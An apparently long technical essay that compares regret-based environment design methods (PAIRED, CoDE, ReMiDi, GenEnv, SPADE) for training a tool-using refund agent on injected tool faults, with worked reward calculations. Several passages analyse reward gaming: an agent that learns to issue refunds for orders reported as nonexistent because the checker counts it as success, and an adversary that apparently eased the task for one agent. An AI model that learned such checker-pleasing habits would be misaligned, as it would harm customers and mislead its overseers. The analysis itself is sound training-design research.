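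Correcting the checker changes the regret. Suppose the checker required an honest report under fault 4 that the order could not be found, and all of the agent's current failures are such reports. The agent would then succeed 90% of the time and the best policy would always succeed, so regret would drop from 0.7 to 0.1.

The same correction would make total blockage useful. If an honest report counted as success, an agent that kept looping would have a regret of 1, and the adversary would choose total blockage until the agent learned to stop.

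### When two environments look the same

Designers might hope to discourage reckless refunds by also training on the second version of the task suggested for replay tests, in which the order really is missing. But the agent cannot tell the two versions apart. Suppose it issues the refund with probability x after reading "no such order". Its regret is 0.8(1 − x) when the reply is false and x when it is true. The larger of the two is smallest when

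0.8(1 − x) = x, which gives x ≈ 0.44.

When an order does not exist, the minimax regret policy would therefore try to refund it 44% of the time. Its regret is 0.44 and cannot go lower, because regret compares the agent in each environment with the best policy for that environment, chosen as if the environment were known.

This remaining regret also limits what else the agent learns. Once the agent completes more than about 46% of tasks with a blocked lookup, its regret there is below 0.44, and the adversary gets more reward from the two cases that the agent can't tell apart. The agent would then stop getting practice with the substitute tool about halfway to the 90% completion rate that is possible.

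Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, observed this kind of stagnation in an experiment where an agent had to pull the correct lever out of 64. Sometimes the agent could see which lever was correct, and sometimes it had to guess, with ten times as much reward at stake. A method that selected training levels by their exact regret chose the guessing version almost every time, and the resulting agent did badly even when it could see the correct lever.

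Their remedy, ReMiDi, first trains on the levels with the highest regret. It then sets aside every level that the agent cannot distinguish from those and continues with the rest. In the lever game, the agent learned to use the visible answer perfectly. Beukman and colleagues designed these experiments to provoke the problem and note that it has not been major in many earlier benchmarks, partly because practical estimates of regret are inexact.

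For the refund agent, ReMiDi would bring back practice with timeouts and blocked lookups. It would not make the agent more careful about missing orders, because ReMiDi keeps the behaviour already learned on the levels it sets aside, including issuing refunds for orders that do not exist.

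## Generated web forms: how the antagonist baseline fails

Dennis and colleagues tested PAIRED on mazes and a hopping robot, tasks that have little in common with looking up orders. In 2021, Gur and colleagues tried regret on tasks closer to tool use. They trained an adversary to build websites, and agents to log in, shop and book flights on them. The original PAIRED algorithm failed to learn these tasks. Its failures, and the fixes researchers have tried since, show when an antagonist's score is a poor substitute for the best achievable score.

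### Building websites from forty parts

The adversary starts with an empty site and chooses how many pages the site may have. It then repeatedly picks a ready-made part and a page to put it on. It can also choose SKIP, which adds nothing and keeps the site small.

Of the 40 parts, 26 are active ones, such as a box for a first name or a menu of cabin classes. Adding an active part also adds a matching item to the agent's instruction. The other 14, such as footers and image carousels, either distract the agent or lead to another page.

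The agent reads the page's structure and an instruction such as "Departure Date: Friday". With each action, it enters one item from the instruction into one page element. It receives a share of the reward for each correct field, a small penalty at every step, and a final reward of 1 or −1.

Gur and colleagues used whole parts because an adversary that placed individual labels and boxes could put "First Name" above the box for a username, leaving the agent no way to know what to enter. Like the registry in *Bench2Robust*, the list of parts excludes a kind of unfair task before training starts. It also excludes impossible tasks, so these experiments test whether regret finds a suitable difficulty, not whether it deters the adversary from blocking the agent completely.

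### Flexible roles and a difficulty budget

The researchers made two changes to PAIRED. First, they removed the fixed roles of protagonist and antagonist. Two agents attempt each site, both learn from their own task rewards, and whichever scores higher serves as the antagonist for that site. With scores R₁ and R₂, the adversary earns

max(R₁, R₂) − (R₁ + R₂)/2 = |R₁ − R₂|/2.

The second change was a difficulty budget. Training makes the adversary less likely to choose SKIP when the better agent's reward is positive, so sites get fuller, and more likely to choose it when the reward is negative. This pushes the adversary to simplify sites that defeat both agents, which regret alone does not do. For this to work, the refund checker would have to score failure as −1, because a score of 0 would remove the push towards easier tasks when both agents fail.

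With both changes, the agents completed more than 80% of the easiest test tasks. The same team then developed the method into CoDE (Compositional Design of Environments). *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (Gur, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) compares CoDE with the original PAIRED. CoDE averages several attempts by each agent before it picks the better agent. It also rewards the adversary for adding parts when the better agent does well and penalises the adversary for adding them when that agent does badly. Both methods used two agents, and the results are averages over five training runs.

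| Test website | Items in the instruction | PAIRED | CoDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 5 | 20% | 92% |
| Address | 7 | 8% | 98% |
| Payment | 5 | 16% | 93% |
| Flight booking | 7 | 20% | 95% |
| Shopping | 12 | 6% | 95% |

The agents had not seen these sites, but the researchers built them from the same 40 parts as the training sites. In a harder experiment, they trained agents with 3,500 parts taken from 200 real websites and tested them on real sites held out from training. Success rates on the held-out sites ranged from 9% on the hardest payment forms to 63% on one set of login pages.

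Much of the improvement came from the budget. An adversary with the budget but without regret was good enough for simpler tasks such as payment, although it did worse than full CoDE on more complicated ones. The table is therefore stronger evidence that controlling difficulty helps than that regret does.

The budget would be hard to transfer to tool faults because it measures difficulty by the number of parts. An agent may recover more easily from five timeouts than from one blocked refund tool. Gur and colleagues also report, based on preliminary tests, that the budget does not suit tasks with unreachable goals.

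These results are now mainly of historical interest. The agents were small recurrent networks trained from scratch to fill in forms, which took about a week on one processor. Later web agents, including the one in *AdvSim2Real*, are language models that can read a form before this kind of training begins. Research on environment design moved towards replaying the most useful randomly generated environments, then returned to learned adversaries with better training methods. *GenEnv* and *SPADE* have since applied generated tasks and environments to language-model agents. The antagonist baseline's weaknesses don't depend on the size of the agents, so they would matter for a tool emulator too.

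### A weak antagonist hides useful faults

When a recoverable fault defeats both agents, the adversary earns no reward, so training doesn't encourage it to propose that fault again or try an easier version. Gur and colleagues saw this in generated rooms where agents had to find keys and open doors. Often no agent earned any reward, so regret was zero and training stalled. PAIRED solved 16% of the test tasks, and CoDE solved 45%.

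Replacing the antagonist with a perfect agent would cause the opposite problem. The CoDE paper illustrates this with a chain of states that the agent must cross to earn any reward. The best policy always crosses the chain, so true regret is highest for the longest chain, where the learner almost never succeeds.

The same thing would happen with tool faults. Suppose recovery takes several steps, and one wrong step ruins the attempt. The protagonist gets each step right 50% of the time and the antagonist 70%, while the best policy never makes a mistake.

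| Steps needed | Protagonist's success | Antagonist's success | True regret | Regret against the antagonist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.996 | 0.05 |

An adversary rewarded with true regret would make recovery take as many steps as possible. When the imperfect antagonist is the baseline, the adversary earns the most for a two-step recovery, which the protagonist still completes a quarter of the time. The most useful antagonist is therefore somewhat better than the protagonist but not perfect. Developers who use a much stronger language model as the antagonist would need another way to limit difficulty.

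Flexible roles help when the two agents learn different things, because either one can reveal that a fault is recoverable, but they can't help when neither agent has found the recovery. The evidence for them outside web forms is weak. In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tried flexible roles in mazes and got worse results than when they kept PAIRED's roles and encouraged more exploration. Their flexible version also replaced the learned adversary with random edits, so the roles may not have caused the worse results.

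### Lucky runs count as regret

PAIRED compares the antagonist's best return in M attempts with the protagonist's mean return. Dennis and colleagues found that this gave the adversary a less noisy reward than comparing single attempts. Using the best return makes sense in a maze with fixed walls, where one success proves that a route exists. When tools behave randomly, one success may only show that the antagonist was lucky.

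When a coin flip decides whether the refund tool works, the true regret is zero. With a separate flip for each attempt and M = 5, the antagonist succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.5⁵ = 0.969. The average regret estimate is therefore 0.969 − 0.5 = 0.469, which is entirely error.

The next table applies the estimator to all five refund faults, with an antagonist that already follows the best policy.

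| Fault | True regret | Best of five minus mean | Mean minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timeout | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2. Blocked lookup with a substitute | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 3. Total blockage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. False "no such order" | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 5. Coin flip | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |

The best-of-five estimates are almost the same as the original reward for failure, except that total blockage earns nothing. The coin flip now earns more than the timeout. The false "no such order" now earns more than the blocked lookup, with which it had tied.

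The bias gets worse as the antagonist makes more attempts. If the refund tool works in only one episode out of ten, each agent succeeds 10% of the time, but the false regret is 0.31 with five attempts and 0.78 with twenty. An adversary could earn a high reward by making the tool almost always fail, as long as the antagonist succeeded at least once.

Comparing mean with mean removes the bias, and extra attempts then make the estimate more accurate. With few attempts it is still noisy. At five attempts per agent, the coin flip scores 0.4 or more about 17% of the time, which would make it look at least as useful as the timeout. Reinforcement learning averages out such errors if the adversary proposes similar faults often enough. A search that keeps the highest-scoring faults would collect ones that scored well by chance, so designers should retest the faults it keeps before training on them.

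Using means also loses an advantage of the original estimator. If the antagonist finds the substitute tool in one attempt out of five, its best score immediately shows that recovery is possible, while its mean rises by only 0.2. Designers could get both benefits by flipping the coin once in advance and using the result for every attempt. Both agents would then succeed on heads and fail on tails, so either estimator would give zero.

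Flexible roles bring back some of the bias because the adversary's reward is half the absolute difference between the agents, so luck in either direction raises it. With one attempt each, the coin flip yields an average reward of 0.25, while a timeout that one agent always survives and the other survives 60% of the time yields only 0.20. Averaging five attempts per agent, as CoDE's formula allows, cuts the coin flip's average reward to 0.12. Designers could remove the rest of the bias by using one set of attempts to decide which agent is better and a separate set to measure the gap.

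An estimate that doesn't use a second agent can have the same problem. Jiang and colleagues scored mazes by taking the highest return so far and subtracting the return predicted by the agent's value estimate. If a fault depends on a coin flip that is redrawn on every attempt, the highest return becomes 1 after the first success and stays there, while an accurate prediction at the start of an attempt is 0.5. The fault would keep a score of about 0.5 however long training continued.

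### Help for the antagonist

The adversary can also raise its reward by making the task easier for the antagonist. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, describes an attempt to use PAIRED on a simulated robot. The adversary could change a joint's resistance during an episode. It seemed to apply stronger forces to the protagonist and ease the task for the antagonist, and the training didn't work.

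The researchers never fully established how the adversary distinguished the agents. The agents may have begun to move differently, so that the adversary could tell them apart by the robot's position. The antagonist, which earned the same regret as the adversary, might even have learned to return to positions the adversary could recognise.

Even if the agents' names were hidden, a tool emulator would have plenty of similar clues, since one agent might search by email and the other by order number, or they might phrase their queries differently. Making the emulator commit to a fault before either agent starts, as suggested earlier for PAIRED, prevents it from changing the fault during the episode. But the emulator could still choose a rule such as "the lookup fails if the query contains a capital letter", which would make one agent fail because of a meaningless habit.

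Designers could prevent this by having the emulator choose faults from a fixed list, as Gur's adversary chose from a list of parts. The list might specify the tool, the type of error and how long it lasts, but not the wording of a call. Training the antagonist on its own task reward, as with flexible roles, would also remove its incentive to send signals. The adversary would still gain from treating the agents differently.

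Even when both agents face the same environment, the adversary can choose one that happens to favour the antagonist. Jiang and colleagues observed this in a car-racing simulation, where PAIRED's adversary made simple tracks on which the antagonist did well and the protagonist did badly. Mediratta and colleagues later found that the protagonist still couldn't drive simple round tracks after 5 million training steps, although the antagonist had learned to do so with the same algorithm and tracks. Regret stayed high, so the adversary had little incentive to generate different tracks.

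Replay reduces the damage. In REPAIRED, Jiang and colleagues' version of PAIRED, both agents first attempt each new track without learning from it. The algorithm stores the tracks with the highest estimated regret for each agent, and the agents train only on those. The researchers tested the trained agents on copies of 20 Formula One tracks.

| Training method | Average return on Formula One tracks |
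|---|---|
| Random tracks | 341 |
| PAIRED | 19 |
| PAIRED with replay (REPAIRED) | 293 |
| Random tracks with replay | 534 |

Replay recovered most of the performance PAIRED had lost, but the agent still did no better than one trained on random tracks, and the best method had no learned adversary.

Mediratta and colleagues repaired the adversary's training instead. They noticed that the adversary often settled too early on a narrow range of environments, so they gave it and both agents an entropy bonus, a reward for varied choices. They also trained the protagonist to imitate the antagonist. On twelve test mazes, PAIRED alone solved 24%. Adding only imitation lowered this to 18%, adding only the entropy bonus raised it to 45%, and adding both raised it to 59%. Training on random mazes with replay reached 64%, but its lead over PAIRED with both additions was within the variation between the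 five training runs.

In car racing, a version in which both agents imitated each other beat random tracks with replay, so a learned adversary can compete with random search. However, the best combination of repairs differed between environments. In another set of mazes, the entropy bonus worked best without imitation.

Imitation would be risky for the refund agent. If the antagonist succeeds by issuing refunds for orders that the lookup returns as nonexistent, the protagonist will copy that habit. Designers would first have to remove such runs or correct the checker so that it no longer counts them as successes.

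### Regret that training cannot reduce

An adversary can also earn regret indefinitely from environments that the agent can't tell apart, such as one where "no such order" is false and one where it is true. ReMiDi sets such environments aside once the agent can't reduce that regret any further.

Beukman and colleagues also tested the problem in mazes. Some were T-shaped, with nothing to show which arm held the goal. The agent could only guess, for a reward of 1 or −1, so its regret stayed at 1. In ordinary mazes, its regret was at most 0.9. A method that selected mazes by their exact regret trained almost entirely on the T-shaped ones, and the agent did poorly on ordinary mazes. ReMiDi trained on the T-shaped mazes first, then excluded them, and the agent did better.

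The difference was larger for simulated walking robots, which had to guess a hidden action in some training levels. In later tests of ordinary walking, a robot called Ant scored 257 after training with ReMiDi and −50 after training on the levels with the highest regret.

Inexact estimates of regret can make stagnation rarer, but the best-of-M estimate could cause it where exact regret would not. Once the refund agent has mastered timeouts and blocked lookups, timeouts earn the adversary about 0 and blocked lookups about 0.1. The coin flip still earns 0.469, because training can't change it. The adversary would then keep choosing the coin flip, from which the agent can learn nothing. Comparing means or fixing the flip is enough to prevent this, so ReMiDi isn't needed here.

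For the two "no such order" cases, better estimates don't help and something like ReMiDi is necessary. Such a method must check whether the agent's observations could also have come from an environment already set aside. Beukman and colleagues could calculate this exactly in their experiments but note that doing so may be impractical elsewhere. A language model emulator might word the same error as "no such order" or "order not found", and an exact comparison would treat these as different observations. Fixed wording for error messages would make the comparison easier. Otherwise, designers would need another model to judge whether two histories give the agent the same information.

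### The cost in extra runs

A second agent's attempts take little compute in a maze, but a refund agent may need dozens of tool calls per attempt, with one model generating each call and another generating each reply. The table shows the estimated number of episodes each method needs for every eight that the protagonist learns from. The estimates assume eight attempts per agent on each fault and, for methods with replay, equal numbers of new and replayed faults.

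| Method | Protagonist's training episodes | Other episodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| PAIRED | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Random faults with replay | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| PAIRED with replay | 8 | 24 | 32 |

If an episode has 30 tool calls, it needs about 60 model calls. Training on 10,000 groups of eight episodes would take 4.8 million model calls with random faults, 9.6 million with PAIRED and 19.2 million with PAIRED and replay. These counts exclude the adversary's own output, which should be short if it only has to choose a fault, and the computation for updating the models.

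Jiang and colleagues report that the same number of training steps took about 40 hours with random mazes, 100 with replay and 160 with PAIRED. These ratios are higher than those for replay and PAIRED in the table, but the hours are only a rough guide because training time is divided differently for small networks in a fast simulator than for language models.

Accurate estimates for individual faults would take many more episodes. When both agents succeed about half the time, eight attempts each give a standard error of 0.25 on the difference between their means. Reducing that to 0.1 takes 50 attempts each, or 100 long episodes per fault.

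Designers could reduce the number of episodes by running the protagonist first. If it succeeds in all eight attempts, the antagonist can't do better and doesn't need to run. If that happened for half the faults, PAIRED would need a quarter fewer episodes. Replaying a recorded solution can also show, without a second model, that a fault is recoverable, but it can't show how far the protagonist is from learning the recovery.

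## GenEnv and SPADE: paying for intermediate difficulty and for the value of a hint

PAIRED needs a second agent, which doubles the number of episodes, and if that agent is too weak, it hides useful faults. Two newer systems do without one. *GenEnv*, from December 2025, rewards a task generator when the agent succeeds about half the time. *SPADE*, from August 2026, runs the same agent with and without a hint and rewards the generator when the hint helps. Both systems generate whole tasks or environments rather than faults inside a given task, so applying their rewards to the refund faults is an inference.

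### A reward that peaks at 50% success

In *GenEnv*, the agent and the task generator, called the simulator, both start as Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The simulator takes an existing training task and writes variations of it, each with a prompt, tool descriptions and a way to check the answer. The agent attempts a batch of these variations, and its success rate p determines the simulator's reward:

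exp(−b(p − 0.5)²)

The reward is 1 when p is 0.5 and falls equally on both sides. The constant b sets how steeply it falls, but the published settings don't include a value for b.

The researchers fine-tune the simulator on tasks it has written, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. They first discard every batch whose success rate is more than 0.1 from the target. This filter probably matters more than the shape of the reward curve. If b were 10, every remaining batch would have a reward between 0.90 and 1, so the highest weight would be only about 10% more than the lowest.

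A batch of impossible tasks has a success rate p of 0, so the filter removes it and the simulator never learns to imitate it. But p is measured over a whole batch of variations, so if half of them are trivial and half are impossible, p is 0.5 and the simulator earns the full reward.

An average win rate can hide this, as data from *SPADE* show. Late in training, the agent won 62% of its attempts overall, but its win rate was between 20% and 80% in only 31% of the environments. It nearly always won or nearly always lost in the rest.

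### Why aim for one half?

The idea is older than language-model agents. *No Regrets* (2024) calls p(1 − p) "learnability", where p is the agent's success rate on a level, and credits earlier work by Florensa and colleagues and by Tzannetos and colleagues. Tzannetos and colleagues showed, for two simple learning problems, that choosing the level with the highest p(1 − p) gives the agent the largest expected improvement at each step.

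*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) uses the same score in Craftax, a survival game. A language model writes new levels by altering old ones. It alters a level only if the agent solves that level in at least half of its attempts and solves every level already derived from it in fewer than a quarter. A tool emulator could similarly start with a fault the agent usually survives and make it slightly harder.

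They also found that a low success rate doesn't always mean a level is hard. Their agent sometimes ignored the level's goal because it could earn easy points by gathering food and resources. They had to add a large bonus for reaching the goal before the success rate became a reliable measure of difficulty.

*GenEnv* gives a mathematical argument for the 50% target. Suppose an attempt scores r, which is 0 or 1, and S is the gradient of the log-probability of the agent's actions. With the average score as the baseline, the update from that attempt is

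g = (r − p)S.

The average of (r − p)² is p(1 − p). The researchers assume that the average squared length of S stays between two positive constants, for successes and failures alike. The average squared length of g is then proportional to p(1 − p), up to those constants. Since

p(1 − p) = 1/4 − (p − 1/2)²,

it is largest when the agent succeeds half the time.

This measures the size of the updates, not whether the agent learns anything from them. For the coin flip, p(1 − p) is at its maximum of 0.25, even though the updates cancel out.

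The argument also leaves out GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. This division makes the squared advantages average 1 in every group with mixed scores, whether one attempt succeeded or four, so a task's average squared advantage across groups depends only on how often its groups are mixed. The table compares the two measures for groups of eight attempts.

| Agent's success rate | p(1 − p), as a share of its maximum | Chance of a mixed group |
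|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 99% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 57% |

By the GRPO measure, a blocked lookup that the agent recovers from 20% of the time is almost as informative as a task at the 50% target, so a narrow band around 50% would exclude many useful faults.

Success rates are also noisy. The researchers prove that, with enough attempts, the reward ranks tasks correctly by their distance from the target. With n attempts on each of two tasks, the chance of a wrong ranking is at most 4·exp(−(2/9)d²n), where d is the difference between their distances. For the timeout and the blocked lookup, d is 0.2, so the formula guarantees a 95% chance of a correct ranking only after about 490 attempts on each. This bound is conservative, but with eight attempts on each, the blocked lookup would earn at least as much reward as the timeout about 31% of the time.

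### The coin flip wins

With b = 10 as an illustration, the five refund faults earn these rewards now, and these once the agent has learned to do as well as the best policy:

| Fault | Agent's success now | Reward now | Best policy's success | Reward later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timeout | 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.08 |
| 2. Blocked lookup with a substitute | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 3. Total blockage | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
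| 4. False "no such order" | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.41 |
| 5. Coin flip | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.5 | 1.00 |

Total blockage gets the lowest reward, as the designers want. The coin flip gets the highest, even though no agent can do better on it, and its reward stays at 1.00 however long training continues. The reward for each of the other solvable faults peaks when the agent succeeds half the time, then falls as the agent improves.

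With the 0.1 filter, only the timeout and the coin flip would contribute to the adversary's training at first. The blocked lookup would contribute only after the agent had learned by some other means to use the substitute. The reward for the false "no such order" is highest when the agent ignores the lookup often enough to succeed half the time, so the adversary would produce more of these faults just as the agent was picking up this bad habit.

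An adversary can earn a high reward without knowing anything about the agent's weaknesses. If the agent completes 90% of refunds with working tools, the adversary can block every route in 44% of episodes. Success then drops to about 50%, and the reward rises to about 1.

Designers could prevent this by fixing the result of the flip before the agent's attempts and computing a separate success rate for each result. The agent would then succeed either 90% of the time, earning the adversary 0.20, or never, earning it 0.08. This wouldn't work if the success rate covered a batch of different faults, as it does for tasks in *GenEnv*, because the adversary could block everything in 44% of the batch.

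### What GenEnv achieved

Training raised the 7-billion-parameter agent's average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 53.6. The score rose most on ALFWorld, from 14.2 to 54.5, and on the function-calling benchmark BFCL, from 7.0 to 41.8. On TravelPlanner it rose only from 14.3 to 16.6. The researchers split the ALFWorld tasks into single steps and scored each BFCL turn on its own, so the two largest gains are weak evidence that the agent can recover from a problem that began several steps earlier.

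Comparing the full system with one that used an untrained simulator gives a better idea of what the reward contributed. The untrained simulator also wrote new tasks throughout training, but the full system did 12.3% better. The full system also slightly outperformed training on tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written in advance, with a validation score of 0.458 compared with 0.438, although the Gemini data set was 3.3 times the size of the original training set.

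The agent's success rate on generated tasks rose from 13.8% to between 40% and 60% and stayed there for most of training. The researchers conclude that the simulator avoided both trivial and impossible tasks, but an average success rate can't establish that. The share of unsolved tasks is more informative. It fell faster than with the untrained simulator, though some of this decline could reflect the agent's progress. The researchers don't describe any test of whether the remaining unsolved tasks were possible.

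### SPADE: the same agent with a hint

In *SPADE*, one language model both writes environments and solves them. As the designer, it writes a Python program with simulated tools, a database and three to five customer instructions. As the agent, it receives the instructions one at a time, calls the tools, and earns a reward only if it completes every instruction.

The model also writes a hint of a few sentences after reading the environment's code. For tool tasks, the hint is a plan, such as looking up a record, updating it and then reconciling the result. The agent still has to find the details by calling the tools. It makes 16 attempts with the hint and 16 without, and the difference is the hint-based regret:

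regret = average return with the hint − average return without it.

The researchers distinguish three cases:

- If the agent succeeds with the hint but not without it, regret is high and the environment is worth training on.
- If it succeeds either way, regret is low because the agent has mastered the environment.
- If it fails either way, regret is low because the environment is too hard or impossible.

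This estimates regret as PAIRED does, but with the hinted agent in place of the antagonist. The hinted agent has the same weights as the agent in training, so it needs no separate training and can't develop different skills the way the antagonist did in car racing. The hint raised the average return from 0 to 1 in one generated game and from 0.30 to 0.65 in another.

Regret makes up less than half of the designer's actual reward, which is

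0.4 × regret term + 0.6 × band term.

The regret term is zero if the hint doesn't help. Otherwise it is the regret divided by 0.15, capped at 1, so a regret of 15 percentage points gives the same value as a regret of 70. The band term is 1 when the agent wins 40% to 60% of its attempts without the hint. Outside that range it falls steadily, reaching zero at 15% and 85%.

### Testing hints on tool faults

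For a tool fault, the hint could tell the agent what is broken and which route still works. The table applies the *SPADE* reward to three of the refund faults. It assumes exact success rates and a hint good enough for the agent to match the best policy.

| Fault | Hint | Success without / with hint | Regret term | Band term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Blocked lookup | "The lookup is blocked. List the customer's orders instead." | 0.2 / 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 |
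| 4. False "no such order" | "The order exists. Issue the refund." | 0.1 / 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 5. Coin flip | "The refund tool may be down. If it is, nothing else works." | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |

The hint shows that the agent can learn nothing from the coin flip, but the band term still gives the coin flip 0.60, more than the blocked lookup earns. The timeout earns 1.0 at first. Once the agent has mastered the faults it can learn to survive, the timeout and the blocked lookup earn nothing, the false reply earns 0.12, and the coin flip still earns 0.60.

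Two sets of 16 attempts at the coin flip usually differ by chance, and the reward counts the difference only when the hinted attempts did better. The coin flip's regret term therefore averages 0.33 instead of zero, which raises its total reward to about 0.73.

Multiplying the two terms instead of adding them would give a fault no reward unless the hint helped. With exact rates, the coin flip would earn 0 and the blocked lookup 0.2, but with 16 attempts the coin flip would still earn about 0.33 by chance. Deciding the flip's outcome in advance is a better remedy. Both terms are then zero if the tool fails, and also if it works, provided the agent always completes the refund.

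The false "no such order" reply poses a different problem, because success with the hint shows only that the task is solvable. Designers could apply the two-version test suggested for replayed solutions by requiring the same hint to work when the order really is missing. A hint to list the customer's orders instead would be good advice in both versions. If the hint were "Issue the refund", the adversary would get no reward for the false reply, because a refund would be wrong when the order is missing.

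A rule in *SPADE*'s instructions to the designer suggests another safeguard. In some tasks, the customer doesn't state a value that the agent needs, such as an order number, and the tool that makes the change must reject guesses. If the refund tool required a number that only the lookup returned, and the lookup falsely replied "no such order", the agent would have no valid number to enter even if it ignored the reply. The task would then be impossible, and a hint that didn't reveal the number would not help, so regret would be zero.

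### What the equilibrium proof assumes

The researchers prove a result about a simplified game. The designer chooses how often to use each environment and earns the hint-based regret, while the agent earns its return without hints. The proof makes three assumptions:

- The designer uses only valid environments.
- With the hint, any agent gets the best return that an agent without the hint could get in that environment.
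- Whatever an agent achieves with hints, some agent can achieve in every environment without them.

The second assumption makes hint-based regret equal to true regret. Together with the third, it also means that a single policy can be optimal everywhere. At a Nash equilibrium, the agent must do as well as that policy in the environments the designer uses, so regret there is zero. If regret were positive in any other environment, the designer could do better by switching to it. Regret must therefore be zero everywhere, so the agent does as well as possible in every valid environment without hints.

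The false "no such order" breaks the third assumption, because no agent without the hint can act correctly in both versions of the task. As with PAIRED, regret across the two versions never falls to zero.

The proof also treats the hints as fixed, so it doesn't cover a designer that learns to write hints that inflate its reward. And it omits the band term, which makes up 60% of the reward in practice. In the proof's equilibrium, the designer gets no reward from any environment. With the band term added, it could still get a reward from environments where even the best policy wins only about half the time, such as the coin flip.

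### How SPADE checks its tool environments

Before training on an environment, the system starts it, resets it and tries a few actions to see whether it crashes. Tool environments have to pass two more tests. A program resets the environment several times with different random seeds and rejects it if any success criterion causes an error every time. A language model then looks for criteria that no tool can meet, that are already met at the start, or that depend on information the agent can't find.

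The designer's instructions describe such flaws as the biggest source of broken environments. In one example, a shop has one tool that creates a refund without storing its number and another that needs that number to process it, so no agent could complete the refund. The designer is told to trace its own solution mentally, but the published account of the checks doesn't mention running it. Replaying a solution, as in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents*, would be a stronger test.

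One published example from late in training contains an error that the language model's check missed but should have caught. The customer's first instruction is to find all new, high-priority support tickets. The criterion is met if the database contains exactly two such tickets. Searching for tickets doesn't change how many there are, so either the criterion was already met or the search couldn't meet it.

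In about one task in seven, the instructions call for the designer to include a request that none of the shop's tools can handle, such as a question about tomorrow's weather. The agent completes that step by calling a special tool to decline the request. This gives credit for stopping, which *Bench2Robust* did not do. But if the tool appears only in those tasks, the agent could learn that its presence means something has to be declined. Including the tool in every task would avoid that.

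### Tool-use results and the comparison of rewards

Training improved all three models on each tool-use benchmark. Each cell gives the average score before and after.

| Model | BFCL v4, multi-turn | τ²-bench | ACEBench-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 22.0 → 32.3 | 31.0 → 34.8 | 48.4 → 57.3 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 35.4 → 41.8 | 26.2 → 29.5 | 60.0 → 69.0 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 49.0 → 54.7 | 49.0 → 52.6 | 62.0 → 75.9 |

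About one in five of the tool environments generated in *SPADE* included a problem that the agent had to notice and recover from, such as a locked card or a denied request. These problems are the paper's closest equivalent to recoverable tool faults, but the researchers don't report separately how well the agent handled them.

The table doesn't show whether hint-based regret caused the gains. For tool use, SPADE compares its agents only with published results from other systems, which used different training data and sometimes different base models and test procedures. It tests the designer's reward in a separate experiment with games.

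In that experiment, the 30-billion-parameter model's average on eight reasoning and coding benchmarks rose from 50.2 to 58.3 with the combined reward, and to 55.9 with a learning-progress signal instead. That signal measures how far the agent's return in an environment is from its recent average for the same skill. Computing it doesn't require attempts with hints, but it can reward impossible environments. If the recent average is 0.5, an environment that the agent never solves gets the maximum reward, as does one that it always solves, while one that it solves half the time gets none.

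The experiment therefore compares the combined reward with an alternative that has an obvious weakness. It doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the hint, because the researchers didn't test the band term alone. Results from the smaller models suggest that the band term may account for much of the advantage. The estimated regret was below zero for long stretches of their training, which left the band term as the main reward, yet they still gained 5.2 and 5.7 points on the same eight benchmarks.

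### Hints that mislead or give too much away

Negative regret means the agent did worse with the hint than without it. Because the regret term can't go below zero, a misleading hint makes a useful environment look like one the agent can't learn anything from. If a hint lowers the success rate, it would be better to replace the hint than to discard the fault.

The opposite problem is a hint that gives away the answer. *SPADE* tells the hint writer not to do this, but acknowledges that one hint gave the agent the pattern it needed "almost outright". With such a hint, high regret shows only that the agent can follow directions, which could hide an unfair task. In an example from the designer's instructions, the customer asks for a visit "next week", but the checker requires a date on or after 22 January, which the agent has no way to know. A hint that mentioned the date would let the agent succeed,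 and the designer would earn the full regret term for a task that should have been rejected.

For tool faults, a program could write the hints. If the adversary chooses from a fixed list of faults, its choice identifies the broken tool, and a registry like the one in *Bench2Robust* lists the substitute. The program would insert both names into a standard sentence. Such a hint would be accurate as long as the registry was, and the adversary couldn't add an answer or a secret signal to it. New kinds of faults would still need hints from a person or a model.

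### One model or two?

Using the same weights for the designer and the agent saves memory, but it may limit what either can learn. *SPADE*'s review of earlier work notes that two similar systems, Tool-R0 and R-Zero, did better with separate models. *SPADE* doesn't report such a comparison for its own system.

Shared weights could be a particular problem for tool faults. A model that learned, as the emulator, to write "no such order" for orders that exist might rely on that message less when acting as the agent. It might also miss the same substitute tools in both roles, and would then write a poor hint, fail with and without it, and treat a recoverable fault as unrecoverable. Reading the environment's code should help the model, but a separate hint writer or a registry would be safer.

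### What the hints cost

A success-rate band needs no extra attempts because it uses the agent's own training attempts. Hint-based regret needs additional attempts with the hint, but *SPADE* keeps their share small by using each environment many times. In the tool-use setting, the agent makes 128 attempts without the hint and 16 with it, an increase of 12.5%. For games, the increase is 25%.

The refund agent's 10,000 training groups would take about 5.4 million model calls at *SPADE*'s ratio for tool use, compared with the earlier estimate of 9.6 million for PAIRED. The reduction depends on reusing each fault. If the agent made only eight attempts on a fault before moving to the next, adding eight more with hints would double the number of episodes, as in PAIRED.

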